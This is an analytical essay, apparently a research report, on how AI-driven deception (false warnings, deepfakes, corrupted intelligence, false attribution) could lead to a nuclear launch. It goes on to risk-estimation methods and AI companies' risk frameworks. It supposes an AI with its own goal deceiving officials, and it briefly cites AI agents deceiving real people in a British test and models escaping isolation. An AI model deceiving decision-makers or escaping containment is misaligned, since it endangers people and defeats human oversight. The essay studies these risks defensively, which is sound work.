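| Slow worsening of a crisis | Many officials, and often the public, on both sides | The other side is hostile and preparing for war | Weeks or months, though no single falsehood has to last | Political context, direct lines, leaders' reluctance |

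The times are rough estimates. The estimate for a false warning is based on Blair's timeline, in which a president would have to decide by about the seventeenth minute of an attack.

### False warnings and forged messages

A false attack warning would lead most directly to a launch, because it would put the president under pressure to decide within minutes. It would also face the most checks, from the comparison of satellite data with radar to the president's option to wait.

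The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Cyber-Nuclear Fact Sheet* (2022) warns that hackers could attack the systems that detect incoming missiles, as they could any digital system. Armed forces try to prevent this by keeping nuclear networks apart from the public internet, but it is hard to say where those networks end. Shanahan's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025) points out that the US Air Force alone owns more than 100 nuclear command, control and communications systems. Many ordinary military networks and sensors also feed into them, or could. Isolation doesn't protect against false data that start inside the network, as in NORAD's 1979 alarm, though independent sensors could still show that the data were false.

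A forged launch order would have to get past authentication. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (Byman, Gao and colleagues, 2023) warns that nearly anyone in a conflict can now produce realistic audio, video and text of the other side's political and military leaders. But crews authenticate orders by comparing codes, so it doesn't matter how convincing a voice is. Authentication protects less where officers have a usable weapon and can't reach their superiors, as may have been true on the submarine B-59. It gives no protection if a deceived president orders the launch, because the order would be genuine.

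A forged statement from a rival would target leaders instead of crews. *How Deepfakes Could Lead to Doomsday* (Dumbacher, 2025) gives two examples from the war in Ukraine. A few weeks after Russia invaded in 2022, a fake video showed President Zelensky telling Ukrainians to lay down their weapons. In 2023, another fake made people believe that Vladimir Putin had interrupted state television to announce a full mobilisation. A government that saw a fake declaration of war could telephone the rival and check whether the rival's forces were moving. But according to Dumbacher, Washington has a hotline to Moscow and none to Beijing.

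Dumbacher also describes how a fake could change how leaders interpret a real event. An American leader who had watched a deepfake might mistake a Russian missile test for the start of an attack, or a Chinese live-fire exercise for an attack on an ally. Such a mistake could be harder to correct than a false report of a missile, because radar and satellites would both confirm the test. Further tracking would show where the missile was heading, as it did with the Norwegian rocket in 1995, but not why the rival had launched it.

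### Corrupted intelligence and advice

An AI can influence a decision about missiles without being connected to them, as Geist and Lohn pointed out in their 2018 RAND study, which drew on three workshops of 15 to 19 people. They thought an AI might be able to advise on at least some parts of a nuclear decision by 2040. They also expected that once an AI could outplay people in war games, commanders would trust its suggestions at least as much as those of human advisers. Some participants were sure that people would never let a computer influence decisions about nuclear war, while others could easily imagine getting used to it. Their views seemed to differ by age. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* also expects leaders to use AI increasingly for advice on nuclear decisions.

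To use this pathway, a deceiver would have to convince analysts or their software, then advisers, and finally the leader. These people would have much more time to check a claim than during a missile warning, but they often have nothing as clear as radar to check it against. A satellite may show that a rival has moved its launchers, but not what the rival intends to do with them.

Some false beliefs would be dangerous even if experts had good reasons to doubt them. Geist and Lohn write that an AI system for tracking mobile missile launchers "needs only to be perceived as capable to be destabilizing". Many countries rely on these launchers to survive a first strike, and a launcher can drive away while a weapon is in flight. In RAND's calculations, an attacker whose missiles took ten minutes to arrive would need three 475-kiloton warheads, or five 100-kiloton ones, to cover a single launcher.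 A country's missiles could therefore be much safer than its leaders feared. But if a false report convinced them that a rival could use AI to find and destroy the missiles, they might feel they had to fire first.

Shanahan is more worried about AI that officials don't know about. Intelligence and planning systems outside nuclear command produce assessments that later influence nuclear assessments, sometimes without a label disclosing the use of AI. An official who doesn't know that an AI helped write a report has less reason to ask where its claims came from. Shanahan therefore wants analysts to disclose any use of generative AI in work that supports nuclear options. The false report about a Chinese ship, which circulated a few months after he wrote, apparently carried no such disclosure.

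### Blaming the wrong country

During the Cold War, strategists such as Herman Kahn discussed catalytic war, in which a third party sets off a war between two others. A smaller country might, for instance, explode a nuclear weapon and let one superpower blame the other. No warning sensor could expose this deception, because the attack would be real.

AI could revive this worry. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, say that AI at least as capable as the best human experts could make large-scale deception possible, including by third parties. They don't describe how this would lead to a launch. Hendrycks and colleagues give a more specific example, in which an attacker uses AI to hide the source of a cyberattack.

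Unlike a country that tried to start a catalytic war, an AI acting for itself might not fear retaliation. Investigators would probably suspect known enemies first and might not think of an AI at all.

After a single explosion, with no more missiles in the air, the best protection is time, because leaders who have submarines at sea lose little by waiting for investigators. A denial from the accused government over a direct line should hardly change anyone's mind on its own, since that government would deny responsibility whether or not it was guilty. To be convincing, it would have to offer something that a guilty government couldn't, such as access for inspectors.

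Governments have made false nuclear accusations before. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026), Polina Sinovets argues that Russia risked a war with NATO in October 2022 by running a disinformation campaign about a "dirty bomb", a device that spreads radioactive material. This is some evidence that a false accusation can add to the danger of war. But people rather than an AI ran the campaign, no war followed, and there was no nuclear explosion whose source had to be identified.

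### Many small falsehoods

A deceiver could also make a crisis worse without telling any lie that would matter much by itself. *AI in the information ecosystem and its impact on nuclear escalation*, by the security specialist Herbert Lin in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, covers provocative content, distractions, and claims that are true but misleading. Language models can produce all of these in enormous quantities for users with little expertise. Lin describes how this could contribute to escalation by shaping how people see a crisis, contaminating intelligence, or confusing the signals that nuclear states use to show their intentions.

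Suppose, using invented figures, that officials think there is a 10 percent chance that a rival is preparing to attack. They then see 20 false items, each only 1.2 times as likely to appear if the rival were preparing as if it were not. Nobody would spend much time checking such weak evidence. But if the officials treated them as independent, the 20 items would multiply the odds by 1.2^20, or about 38, and raise the estimate to about 81 percent. Real officials don't update so mechanically, and they would also receive true information pointing the other way. Still, checking only the most alarming reports might not be enough.

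Political context helps people recognise false alarms, as it did in 1979 and probably in 1995. Deception might do the most damage by changing that context. If a campaign convinced each side that the other was preparing for war, both would be worse at recognising false alarms of every kind, including accidental ones.

Something like this may have begun in May 2025, when India and Pakistan fought a short conflict. The Lowy Institute's *Deepfakes nuclear weapons why AI regulation can't wait* describes the two countries watching each other through "a fog of AI-generated half-truths". The conflict did not become nuclear, and it is unclear whether the falsehoods affected either government's decisions. A slow campaign also leaves many decisions between the first lie and a launch, and people could stop at any of them.

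### What "a human stays in control" covers

Governments have mostly responded to fears about AI and nuclear weapons by promising that people will stay in control. The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, quotes such statements, which differ in what they cover, from seven of the nine nuclear-armed states, all except Israel and North Korea.

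The main American promise is to keep a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to "informing and executing" a president's decision to start or stop using nuclear weapons. It appeared in the October 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, an official statement of nuclear policy. Chris McGuire, a former official, told ChinaTalk that people at the Defense Department found the idea weird when he suggested such a promise in 2021. The Trump administration repeated the promise in May 2026, including the word "informing".

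Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made a narrower statement when they met in November 2024, affirming human control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The two governments put the same sentence in their separate accounts of the meeting. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on the issue in Biden's White House, said he wouldn't call it an agreement. In a November 2025 white paper, China said more generally that all relevant weapons systems should be under human control.

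Congress wrote its own version into the defence act for the 2025 fiscal year. Section 1638 makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise" the principle of requiring "positive human actions" to carry out a president's nuclear decisions. The section covers how a decision is carried out but doesn't mention the information it is based on. The Arms Control Association's review lists no later American statute on the subject.

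The UN General Assembly has asked for more than any of these. On 1 December 2025 it passed resolution 80/23, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). The text, reprinted in the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), calls for human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems as a whole, not just the decision to launch. The United Nations recorded 118 votes for, 9 against and 44 abstentions. Six of the nine opponents have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. Four of those six have promised human control, so their votes don't show that they want machines to launch weapons. But the resolution isn't binding, and the countries with most of the warheads voted against it.

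India, which was not among the nine, told a UN committee in October 2026 that humans should decide on nuclear use, according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026). It also acknowledged that AI in nuclear command raises "real questions".

In September 2026, after a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents and a dialogue about very advanced AI, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. The next exchange was due by November. If officials could use the channel to ask whether an alarming report was true, it might protect against deception better than a promise about launch decisions would, but it is unclear whether they could.

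States have not agreed on what "human control" requires in practice. The Swedish peace research institute SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) notes that states share no definitions of terms such as "human in the loop" and "meaningful human control". Russia has opposed including "meaningful human control" in international agreements because the term has no clear legal definition.

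States might also break their promises. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep them, and think automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) asked British members of parliament and members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened Britain with a nuclear attack if it helped Estonia. The respondents found the threat more credible, and were more willing to back down, when Russia had automated it. The crisis was imaginary, but the result suggests that a state could gain something by giving up control, which is another reason to doubt the promises.

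Even if every state kept its promise of human control, a deceived president could still order a strike. If a president reads a false report, questions advisers about it, and then orders a strike, a person has made the decision and people have carried it out, as the promises require. Shanahan thinks the growing agreement about launch authority draws attention away from the harder problem that AI may give leaders false confidence in what they know.

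The American promise covers "informing" a decision, so it also requires a person in the process that produces the warning. That person might notice a mistake, as Petrov did, but the promise doesn't ensure that they know what the AI has done or have the time and independent information to check it.

The promises are still useful because they prevent an AI from firing weapons without convincing anyone. An AI that wanted a launch would then have to persuade people to order it, so keeping machines away from the launch decision makes deception a larger share of the remaining danger.

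### AI in warning, intelligence and planning

Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any nuclear state intending to put AI directly into its nuclear command and control. He thought indirect use, in the systems around it, was "all but certain". He quotes General Anthony Cotton, then head of Strategic Command, who told senators in March 2025 that the command would use AI to "enable and accelerate decision-making" while keeping it subordinate to people. Cotton's statement is hard to reconcile with Shanahan's first claim unless Cotton meant support tools that Shanahan would count as outside the formal system.

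More recent plans come closer to early warning. American warning systems are already partly automated, though people interpret the results. In 2024, according to Agahi, Northrop Grumman was developing software for the US Space Force that uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is a missile. In September 2026, the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for AI that would combine data from satellites, radar and other intelligence sources to find connections that analysts might miss. These are development projects, so they don't show that AI is already judging real warnings.

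AI has spread further in ordinary military work. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil, a platform that gives its employees AI tools. Lin (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, says AI could help nuclear forces plan operations and predict when equipment will need maintenance. Much less is public about other countries. Geist and Lohn mention Russian media reports that Perimeter, the Soviet-era retaliation system, uses some kind of AI, but such reports are weak evidence.

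### Whether to keep AI out of early warning

Dumbacher, a nuclear security specialist at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks governments should keep AI out of early warning and nuclear command and control, but is happy for armed forces to use it for work such as translation, ship maintenance or cybersecurity. One reason is that nobody has launched a nuclear missile attack, so engineers would have to train a detector on missile tests, space-tracking data and synthetic examples. The detector might then report an attack that wasn't happening, and its operators might be unable to see why. She also cites research in which people with an average knowledge of AI tended to defer to it instead of checking for errors, even on national security questions.

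She wants people to keep reporting incoming missiles, launch confirmation to stay only partly automated, and officials in crisis conferences to consider only verified, unaltered data. She argues that accuracy should come before speed because American submarines would survive an attack. She suggests that the law could give intelligence staff time to validate the information behind a strike and require a president to consult congressional leaders before using nuclear weapons first. Both legal measures would help against any kind of deception, including those that don't involve AI in the warning system.

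McGuire takes nearly the opposite view. He told ChinaTalk that it is "profoundly wrong" to read the human-control promise as a ban on AI throughout nuclear command, control and communications. He thinks that AI will greatly improve detection and early warning, and that only the decision to use nuclear weapons has to stay with the president.

Past false alarms are a good argument that AI could make a mistaken launch less likely. Faulty equipment caused several of them, and Agahi describes how AI could look for unusual patterns in sensor readings that suggest a malfunction. It could also compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles. Geist and Lohn thought more reliable warning could make it safer for countries to keep the option of firing before an attack lands. Brookings adds that AI could act as a check on human judgement, since people won't always show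 the restraint they showed in 1962 and 1983.

AI might also help expose forgeries, for example by searching a video for signs of editing or comparing it with other recordings of the same event. But detection tools can help forgers too. Geist and Lohn describe a training method in which one network produces fakes and another tries to recognise them, which makes the fakes more realistic. Keeping a reliable record of where a file came from is probably a better defence than judging how real it looks. Dumbacher notes that one American intelligence agency already labels reports that contain machine-generated content.

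How well an AI handles accidents tells us little about how well it would handle deception. If engineers tested a filter on 1,000 recorded launches and it made no mistakes, they could be 95 percent confident that its error rate on similar launches was below about 0.3 percent. But they would learn almost nothing about its error rate on signals designed to fool it. Geist and Lohn say that testing against an adversary is fully effective only if the testers can imagine every attack the adversary might try. They call this an "impossibly tall order" and add that designers of all military systems have the same problem.

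They also sorted expert opinion at their workshops into three groups. "Complacents" thought the tasks that would upset the nuclear balance were too hard for AI. "Alarmists" thought AI could do such tasks but should have no part in nuclear decisions. "Subversionists" worried most that an enemy could trick the AI. Participants agreed that the riskiest time would be just after an AI gained a new ability, before people understood its limits. This supports Dumbacher's caution for now, but not necessarily a permanent ban.

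Much of the disagreement depends on what the AI is allowed to do. An AI that only points out reasons to doubt a warning could prevent false alarms but couldn't start one. An AI that merges radar and infrared data into a single assessment could undermine the cross-check between them. Even the more cautious use carries a risk, because an enemy that thought it could make the AI dismiss a real attack might be more willing to launch one. But for a country whose submarines would survive, doubting a real warning for a few minutes is much less dangerous than being certain of a false one for that long.

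### The pathway with the fewest barriers

Corrupted intelligence or advice during a crisis seems to face the fewest barriers of any deception that could lead directly to an order to fire. Authentication wouldn't stop it, since the president's order would be genuine. Sensors might not contradict the false claim, because it could be about a rival's plans. Isolated networks would help only partly, because analysts also use information from outside them. Political context would offer less protection than usual, because an attack is easier to believe in during a crisis. The remaining barriers would be the people who check sources and the leader's reluctance to use nuclear weapons.

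A slow campaign of small falsehoods would be easier to begin, but many more decisions would have to go wrong before a launch. Such a campaign is more likely to contribute to a nuclear war by making other errors more believable. A false missile warning would lead most directly to a launch if people believed it, but the checks on it are the best tested. A forged order looks least likely to work, at least in a system like the American one, because it would need valid codes, which persuasion doesn't provide.

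The evidence for the early stages of corrupted intelligence is fairly good. If CNN's sources are right, the false report about the Chinese ship reached people with authority and affected what they did. So did the fake story that Pakistan's defence minister believed, though neither was a deliberate deception by an AI.

The evidence for the last stage is much weaker. No leader is known to have ordered nuclear use because of a false report. A leader's reluctance is a barrier on every pathway except the forged order, so it matters more than any other single safeguard. But it depends partly on what the leader believes. A leader who is convinced that an attack is certain, and that the country's weapons won't survive it, may think waiting is the greater risk. This is less of a problem for the United States than for a country with fewer weapons that could survive a first strike.

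The evidence that an AI would attempt any of this for a goal of its own is even weaker. The experts at RAND's 2017 workshops dismissed the idea of malevolent AIs trying to destroy humanity with nuclear weapons, and worried instead about mistakes, premature use and human adversaries. Their dismissal should not count for much now, because it came long before AI agents deceived strangers during a British cyber test. But nothing published so far shows an AI trying to cause a real nuclear launch.

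## How much of a mechanism a risk judgement needs

Anyone can list the stages an AI's deception would have to pass to cause a launch, though the evidence on some of them is very weak. Whether such a list is enough to judge the risk depends partly on how people use it. In experiments in the 1970s and 1980s, psychologists found that people can underestimate a danger when the list of its causes is incomplete, and overestimate it when they are given a detailed story.

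### Causes missing from the list

In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) asked people to judge why a car might fail to start. They used a fault tree, the kind of diagram that Barrett and colleagues later applied to nuclear war. Its six main branches were the battery, the starting system, the fuel system, the ignition system, other engine problems, and mischief such as vandalism. A seventh covered all other problems. Participants estimated how many out of 100 failures each branch would cause.

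Some participants saw a tree with three of the main branches missing. It still had a branch for all other problems, where they should have put the missing causes. *Facts vs. Fears* (1980), a later paper by the same three researchers, gives the figures. The 93 people who saw the full tree attributed 46.8 percent of failures to the starting system, ignition, mischief and other problems combined, including 7.8 percent to "other". The 29 people whose tree lacked the starting system, ignition and mischief branches should therefore have put about 46.8 percent under "other", but they put 14.0 percent there. Another 26 people, whose tree lacked the battery, fuel and engine branches, put 22.7 percent under "other" when the consistent answer was 61.1 percent.

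Professional mechanics with about 15 years' experience put 21.5 percent under "other" when they should have put 44.1 percent. They made about 41 percent of the needed adjustment, compared with about 16 percent for ordinary people with the same tree. That is a little better than Slovic and colleagues suggest when they call the mechanics almost as insensitive as ordinary people. Only 29 mechanics took part, but a later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about a subject were less biased but still didn't adjust fully.

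Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested several explanations. They attributed the problem mostly to availability, the tendency to judge how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. People gave little weight to causes that the tree left out because those causes did not come to mind. Uncertainty about which branch a cause belonged to also contributed.

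The most relevant result came from a follow-up, in which people who saw an incomplete tree also gave a lower overall estimate of the chance that the car would not start. So an analyst who described three ways an AI could cause a launch but missed three others would probably lead readers to underestimate the total risk. This supports the view that we should not rely on having thought of everything.

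The researchers compared people's answers with those of others who saw the full tree, not with records of real breakdowns. The experiment therefore shows that the two groups gave inconsistent answers, but not that the people with the full tree were right. Long lists can also mislead, because someone who gives every route to disaster at least a 1 percent chance can reach a high total just by listing enough routes.

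### Stories that seem likelier than the event alone

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either one is to happen at all. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, found that people often break this rule, including professional forecasters. In July 1982 they questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland *and* the two countries would suspend relations. The average estimate (a geometric mean) was 0.14 percent for a suspension and 0.47 percent for an invasion and a suspension together.

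The longer story should have had the lower estimate, but its estimate was more than three times as high. Yudkowsky's essay *Conjunction Fallacy* points out that each group saw only one statement, so nobody could have taken the shorter one to mean a break *without* an invasion. Canadian students made the same error about natural disasters. They gave an average probability of 2.2 percent to a North American flood that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1 percent to a Californian earthquake that caused such a flood.

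A motive can have the same effect. In another experiment, students read about a businessman under police investigation and ranked what the police might conclude. When one option was that he had killed an employee, 23 percent of students ranked it as more likely than him being a drug addict. The figure was 50 percent when the option added that he did it to stop the employee talking to the police. Similarly, an account in which an AI has a clear reason to want a war will probably seem more likely than a bare claim that an AI might cause one, even though the account covers fewer of the ways it could happen.

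Public debate can have this effect too. Slovic and colleagues describe how recombinant DNA researchers came to regret drawing attention to the remote risks of their work. People first praised them for their honesty, but then the most frightening scenarios got the most publicity, and many people forgot that the dangers were hypothetical.

People usually conclude from the Istanbul result that 0.47 percent was too high, but it's also possible that 0.14 percent was too low. Forecasters who weren't reminded of Poland may not have thought of anything that could cause a break, just as people with an incomplete fault tree didn't think of the ignition. The two estimates are inconsistent, but the experiment can't show which was closer to the truth. If 0.14 percent was too low for this reason, the two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because in both of them people judged the risk by the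 causes they had in mind.

Tversky and Kahneman say that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but that relying on them to estimate probabilities "can be highly misleading". In particular, people who reason from scenarios tend to judge an outcome that follows from a sequence of likely steps more likely than an equally probable one that could happen in many unlikely ways. A launch caused by deception could be an outcome of the second kind, if there are many ways it could happen and each is improbable.

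People are less likely to judge a combination of events more common than one of its parts when they count cases and estimate the parts separately. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 *and* had had one. Sixty-five percent gave a higher figure for the combination. The error rate was 25 percent when the question asked how many men out of 100, and 11 percent when students also estimated the number of men over 55 first. This is a good reason to divide a story about AI into stages before judging it.

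### What reactor engineers do about missing causes

Engineers who study nuclear power stations have a similar problem, since serious reactor accidents are rare. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 *Reactor Safety Study* combined fault trees with event trees. An event tree starts with something going wrong, such as a break in a cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system according to whether the system works. Analysts multiply the chances along each branch. To use invented numbers, if a pipe breaks once in 1,000 years of operation and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 100, that branch leads to an accident once in 100,000 years.

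In 1978 an official review panel, the Lewis Committee, praised the study's advances but said "we are certain that the error bands are understated", though it could not say by how much. It blamed poor data and poor statistics, among other things. Slovic and colleagues add that the study's experts set their ranges by a procedure that makes people overconfident in experiments. When people give a range that they think has a 98 percent chance of containing the true value, the value falls outside it 20 to 50 percent of the time instead of 2 percent.

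Analysts can also leave out whole causes of failure. At the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, one fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. An analyst who treated the systems as independent, each with a 10 percent chance of failing (another invented figure), would put the chance of losing all five at 1 in 100,000 and miss the possibility that one fire could disable them all. Analysts often leave out human error too. At Three Mile Island, operators repeatedly misdiagnosed what was wrong with the reactor and took the wrong actions, partly because of poor training and a badly designed control room.

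From 1979 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission also systematically used records of near-accidents, which it calls precursors. Analysts take an incident, mark in the event tree which systems failed, and calculate the chance that the remaining ones would have failed too. If the only system left had a 2 percent chance of failing, the incident would count as 0.02 of an accident. Adding up these figures and dividing by the years of operation gives an accident rate. The records can also reveal causes that no analyst had thought of.

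This method needs both things the two sides argue about. Analysts use the event tree to judge how close an incident came to an accident, and they use the incidents to find what the tree missed. The method works less well for nuclear warnings, because engineers can measure how often a valve sticks but not how often a frightened leader would order a launch.

The causes of past false alarms, from a rising moon to a failed telephone switch, would have been very hard to list in advance, but only a few kinds of safeguard stopped the alarms. This history also suggests that it is reasonable to ask which barriers a false belief would have to get past, but not to ask for every way an AI might create one.

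### A four-stage pathway in numbers

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose an analyst wants to estimate the chance that an AI will cause a launch through one pathway in the next ten years. The pathway has the four stages set out earlier: the AI has a goal that a launch would serve, it reaches the relevant people or information, the false belief survives checking, and someone with authority acts on it. The analyst thinks each stage has a 10 to 50 percent chance of happening, given that the earlier ones have happened.

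The lowest possible result is 0.1<sup>4</sup>, or 0.01 percent, and the highest is 0.5<sup>4</sup>, or about 6 percent. So two people who agree on what the stages are, but whose probabilities for each stage differ by a factor of five, could reach results that differ by a factor of 625. The table shows how the range changes under other assumptions.

| Assumption | Lowest chance | Highest chance |
|---|---|---|
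| One pathway, four stages | 0.01 percent | 6 percent |
| One stage split into two, each given 10–50 percent | 0.001 percent | 3 percent |
| Passing the first stage makes each later stage 1.5 times as likely | 0.03 percent | 21 percent |
| Five independent pathways | 0.05 percent | 28 percent |
| Five pathways that share the first and last stages | 0.05 percent | 19 percent |

Splitting a stage in two should not change the overall estimate, because the chances of the two halves should multiply to give the chance of the whole stage. The estimate falls only if the analyst gives each half the same range as a full stage. A sceptic can therefore make a danger look tiny by dividing the pathway into many steps, just as someone who is worried can make it look enormous by listing many pathways.

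Dependence between stages matters more. An AI with a goal that a launch would serve is more likely than an ordinary AI to try to reach officials, and an AI skilled enough to reach them may also be better at getting a lie past their checks. An analyst who estimates each stage without assuming that the AI has passed the earlier ones will miss this and underestimate the overall probability. Dependence can also lower that probability, because a report alarming enough to make a leader consider a nuclear strike will probably be checked more than a routine one.

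Extra pathways raise the total, but shared stages limit how much. Let *g* be the chance that the AI has the goal, *l* the chance that the leader would act on the belief, and *m* the chance that one route gets past the two middle stages. If *g* and *l* are the same for all *n* routes, and the middle stages are independent, the total is

*g* × *l* × (1 − (1 − *m*)<sup>*n*</sup>).

The total can't be higher than *g* × *l*, which is between 1 and 25 percent here, no matter how many routes there are. If no AI ever has such a goal, *g* is zero and the number of routes doesn't matter. Evidence about AI goals or leaders' reluctance is therefore more useful than another scenario.

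Pathways that nobody has listed can only add to the danger. So if the analyst's figures for one pathway are right, the total danger is at least 0.01 percent and could exceed 6 percent. A list of stages can therefore justify concern more easily than it can justify reassurance. But the minimum depends on the analyst's lower figures being right. If the chance that an AI has the goal is really 1 in 10,000 instead of at least 1 in 10, the minimum is wrong.

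### What each purpose requires

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use something close to the middle level of specification. They set out the steps from an initial failure to a permanent catastrophe and ask what could prevent each one. They say that every step needs its own argument, and that evidence for one step does not automatically support the whole pathway. They don't estimate a probability of extinction. Their approach also suits questions about a nuclear launch, which need fewer steps because nobody has to show that humanity couldn't recover.

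A danger deserves study only if researchers have some reason to think that an AI could pass the main stages, because there are too many bare possibilities to study them all. Researchers don't need a probability or a complete list of stages to begin, since finding those is the purpose of the study. RAND's analysts could not have carried out their study of extinction if they had refused to start without a mechanism.

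Estimating a probability usually requires knowing more about the mechanism, although a good count of past cases can replace that knowledge. According to Slovic and colleagues, about 1 in 300 dams fails when its reservoir is first filled. Someone could apply that figure to a new dam without knowing how it would fail. No such count exists for AI deception, so an estimate has to come from the stages. The list of stages would be more useful than a full plan, because a plan would cover only one route.

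Designing a specific defence requires the most detail. Suppose a government labels intelligence reports that an AI helped to write. The label works only if it stays on the report when someone copies the text into another format, so engineers need to know which programs remove it. People inside the armed forces can find this out, but outsiders mostly can't. Publishing it could also help an attacker, which is why Sienicki and Sienicki leave out operational details. It would be unfair to dismiss a public warning for lacking details that its authors should not publish.

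We need to know much less about the mechanism to justify a general defence, such as giving leaders longer to decide. It is enough to know that the danger depends on a hurried decision. In the example with five pathways and shared stages, halving the chance that the leader acts would halve the total risk, whereas blocking one pathway completely would reduce it by a fifth at most. But more time would do little against a deception that had convinced a leader over several months.

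The cost of the measure matters as well. If a measure would remove the danger completely, it is worth its price when

*p* × *L* > *C*,

where *p* is the chance of a launch, *L* is the loss from it and *C* is the cost of the measure over the same ten years. With *p* between 0.01 and 6 percent, a measure that cost 0.005 percent of the loss would be worth buying anywhere in the range. A measure that cost 10 percent of the loss would not be worth buying anywhere in the range, unless unlisted pathways added a lot to the danger. Only for a price in between, such as 1 percent, does the answer depend on where *p* falls, and that is where a better account of the mechanism is most valuable.

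This gives a more precise version of Vermeer's principle that more burdensome precautions need better evidence. Someone who proposes to stop AI development needs to narrow the range or show that even its lower end is high enough to justify stopping.

### Tests that developers and regulators use

AI companies and governments have rules for deciding which dangers to prepare for. The 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* counts a risk as plausible only if one can identify a causal pathway by which advanced AI could lead to severe harm, defined as death or grave injury to thousands of people or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The required pathway is closer to a list of stages than to a full plan, and critics of vague warnings ask for much the same thing.

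Plausibility is only one of five criteria in OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. The risk must also be measurable, severe, "net new" (roughly, not something people could already cause with older tools), and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy. A capability must meet all five, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

A nuclear launch caused by AI deception would easily meet the criteria for severity and immediate harm. It would arguably be plausible too, since the stages of the pathway are known. But it might fail the other two criteria, that a risk be measurable and new. No published test shows how well an AI can deceive warning or command staff, which makes the risk hard to measure. The risk is also arguably not new, because foreign intelligence services can already forge evidence. OpenAI's rules could therefore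 leave out a danger that most people would call plausible. That is defensible for a company deciding where to concentrate its efforts, but it means that the list of tracked risks doesn't cover every plausible one.

OpenAI has a separate group of Research Categories for capabilities that could cause severe harm but don't yet meet the criteria. It is investing in these areas to develop "threat models", meaning accounts of how the harm would happen. In 2025 the categories included nuclear and radiological threats, but that category covered helping people acquire or build such weapons, not deceiving people who already have them. So OpenAI researches a danger before it has a full mechanism, but wants one before giving the danger the highest priority. An earlier beta version of the framework went further and included a workstream for "unknown unknowns", in which OpenAI would look for new categories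 of risk as they emerged.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework doesn't include persuasion among its tracked risks. OpenAI says that persuasion doesn't fit the framework's definition of severe harm and that many of the problems need solutions "at a systemic or societal level". Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, quotes this explanation in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0* and finds it unconvincing. The explanation is partly right for nuclear decisions, because armed forces, not OpenAI, control how officers check a report. But a developer can change how willing or able its model is to deceive people, which armed forces can't easily do.

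OpenAI was still using its Preparedness Framework in 2026. In May, when it published a document on how it meets Californian law and the European Union's code of practice, OpenAI (2026) said the framework "remains the foundation". In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published in August, it reported early evidence that its model Astra might reach the framework's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

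The European code, by contrast, requires companies that sign it to always assess four risks: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Companies then develop scenarios to help analyse each risk, but they must still assess a risk even if they haven't thought of a convincing scenario for it. Harmful manipulation covers the use of persuasion or deception to influence large populations or people who make high-stakes decisions. An AI that deceived a president or a general would fit that description, although the code doesn't single out nuclear launches.

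Companies still have a lot of discretion over the scenarios. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has the company develop risk scenarios and threat models to show how systemic risks might arise, and defines systemic risk to include "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm. A company could describe only a few kinds of manipulation, such as election propaganda, and leave out forged military intelligence, and the fault-tree experiment suggests that readers would be unlikely to notice the omission.

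### Who should have to prove what

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Regulators in industries such as nuclear power require operators to produce one. If AI regulators did the same, the developer would have to show that a system was safe, instead of critics having to show that it was dangerous.

Even so, a safety case doesn't remove the need for a mechanism. A developer can't show that an AI is safe without saying what could go wrong, and can leave something out just as a critic can. Unlike a critic, though, the developer may be able to rule out many pathways at once. If a system can't send messages to anyone outside a laboratory, the developer doesn't need to predict every lie it might tell. That argument depends on the isolation holding, and it didn't hold in the Claude tests that reached the open internet through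 a configuration error.

People who think a mechanism is unnecessary can answer all these rules by pointing out that an accident often reveals the mechanism for the first time, as the fire at Browns Ferry did for many people. The British AI tests are a recent example, since AISI had not seen a need to forbid what its agents then did to real people. After a nuclear launch, it would be too late to add the missing branch to the tree. On this view, a rule that ignores every danger without a known mechanism will do worst with new technology, because people have had the least time to discover its mechanisms.

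Critics can reply that the point is true of every new technology, so it doesn't help anyone choose between dangers. They can also say that precautions against a poorly understood danger can backfire, for example if officers who expect interference mistake an ordinary sensor fault for sabotage. A list of stages would at least show where extra suspicion would help and where it would make accidental war more likely. The critics aren't asking for much, since published information is enough to write that list.

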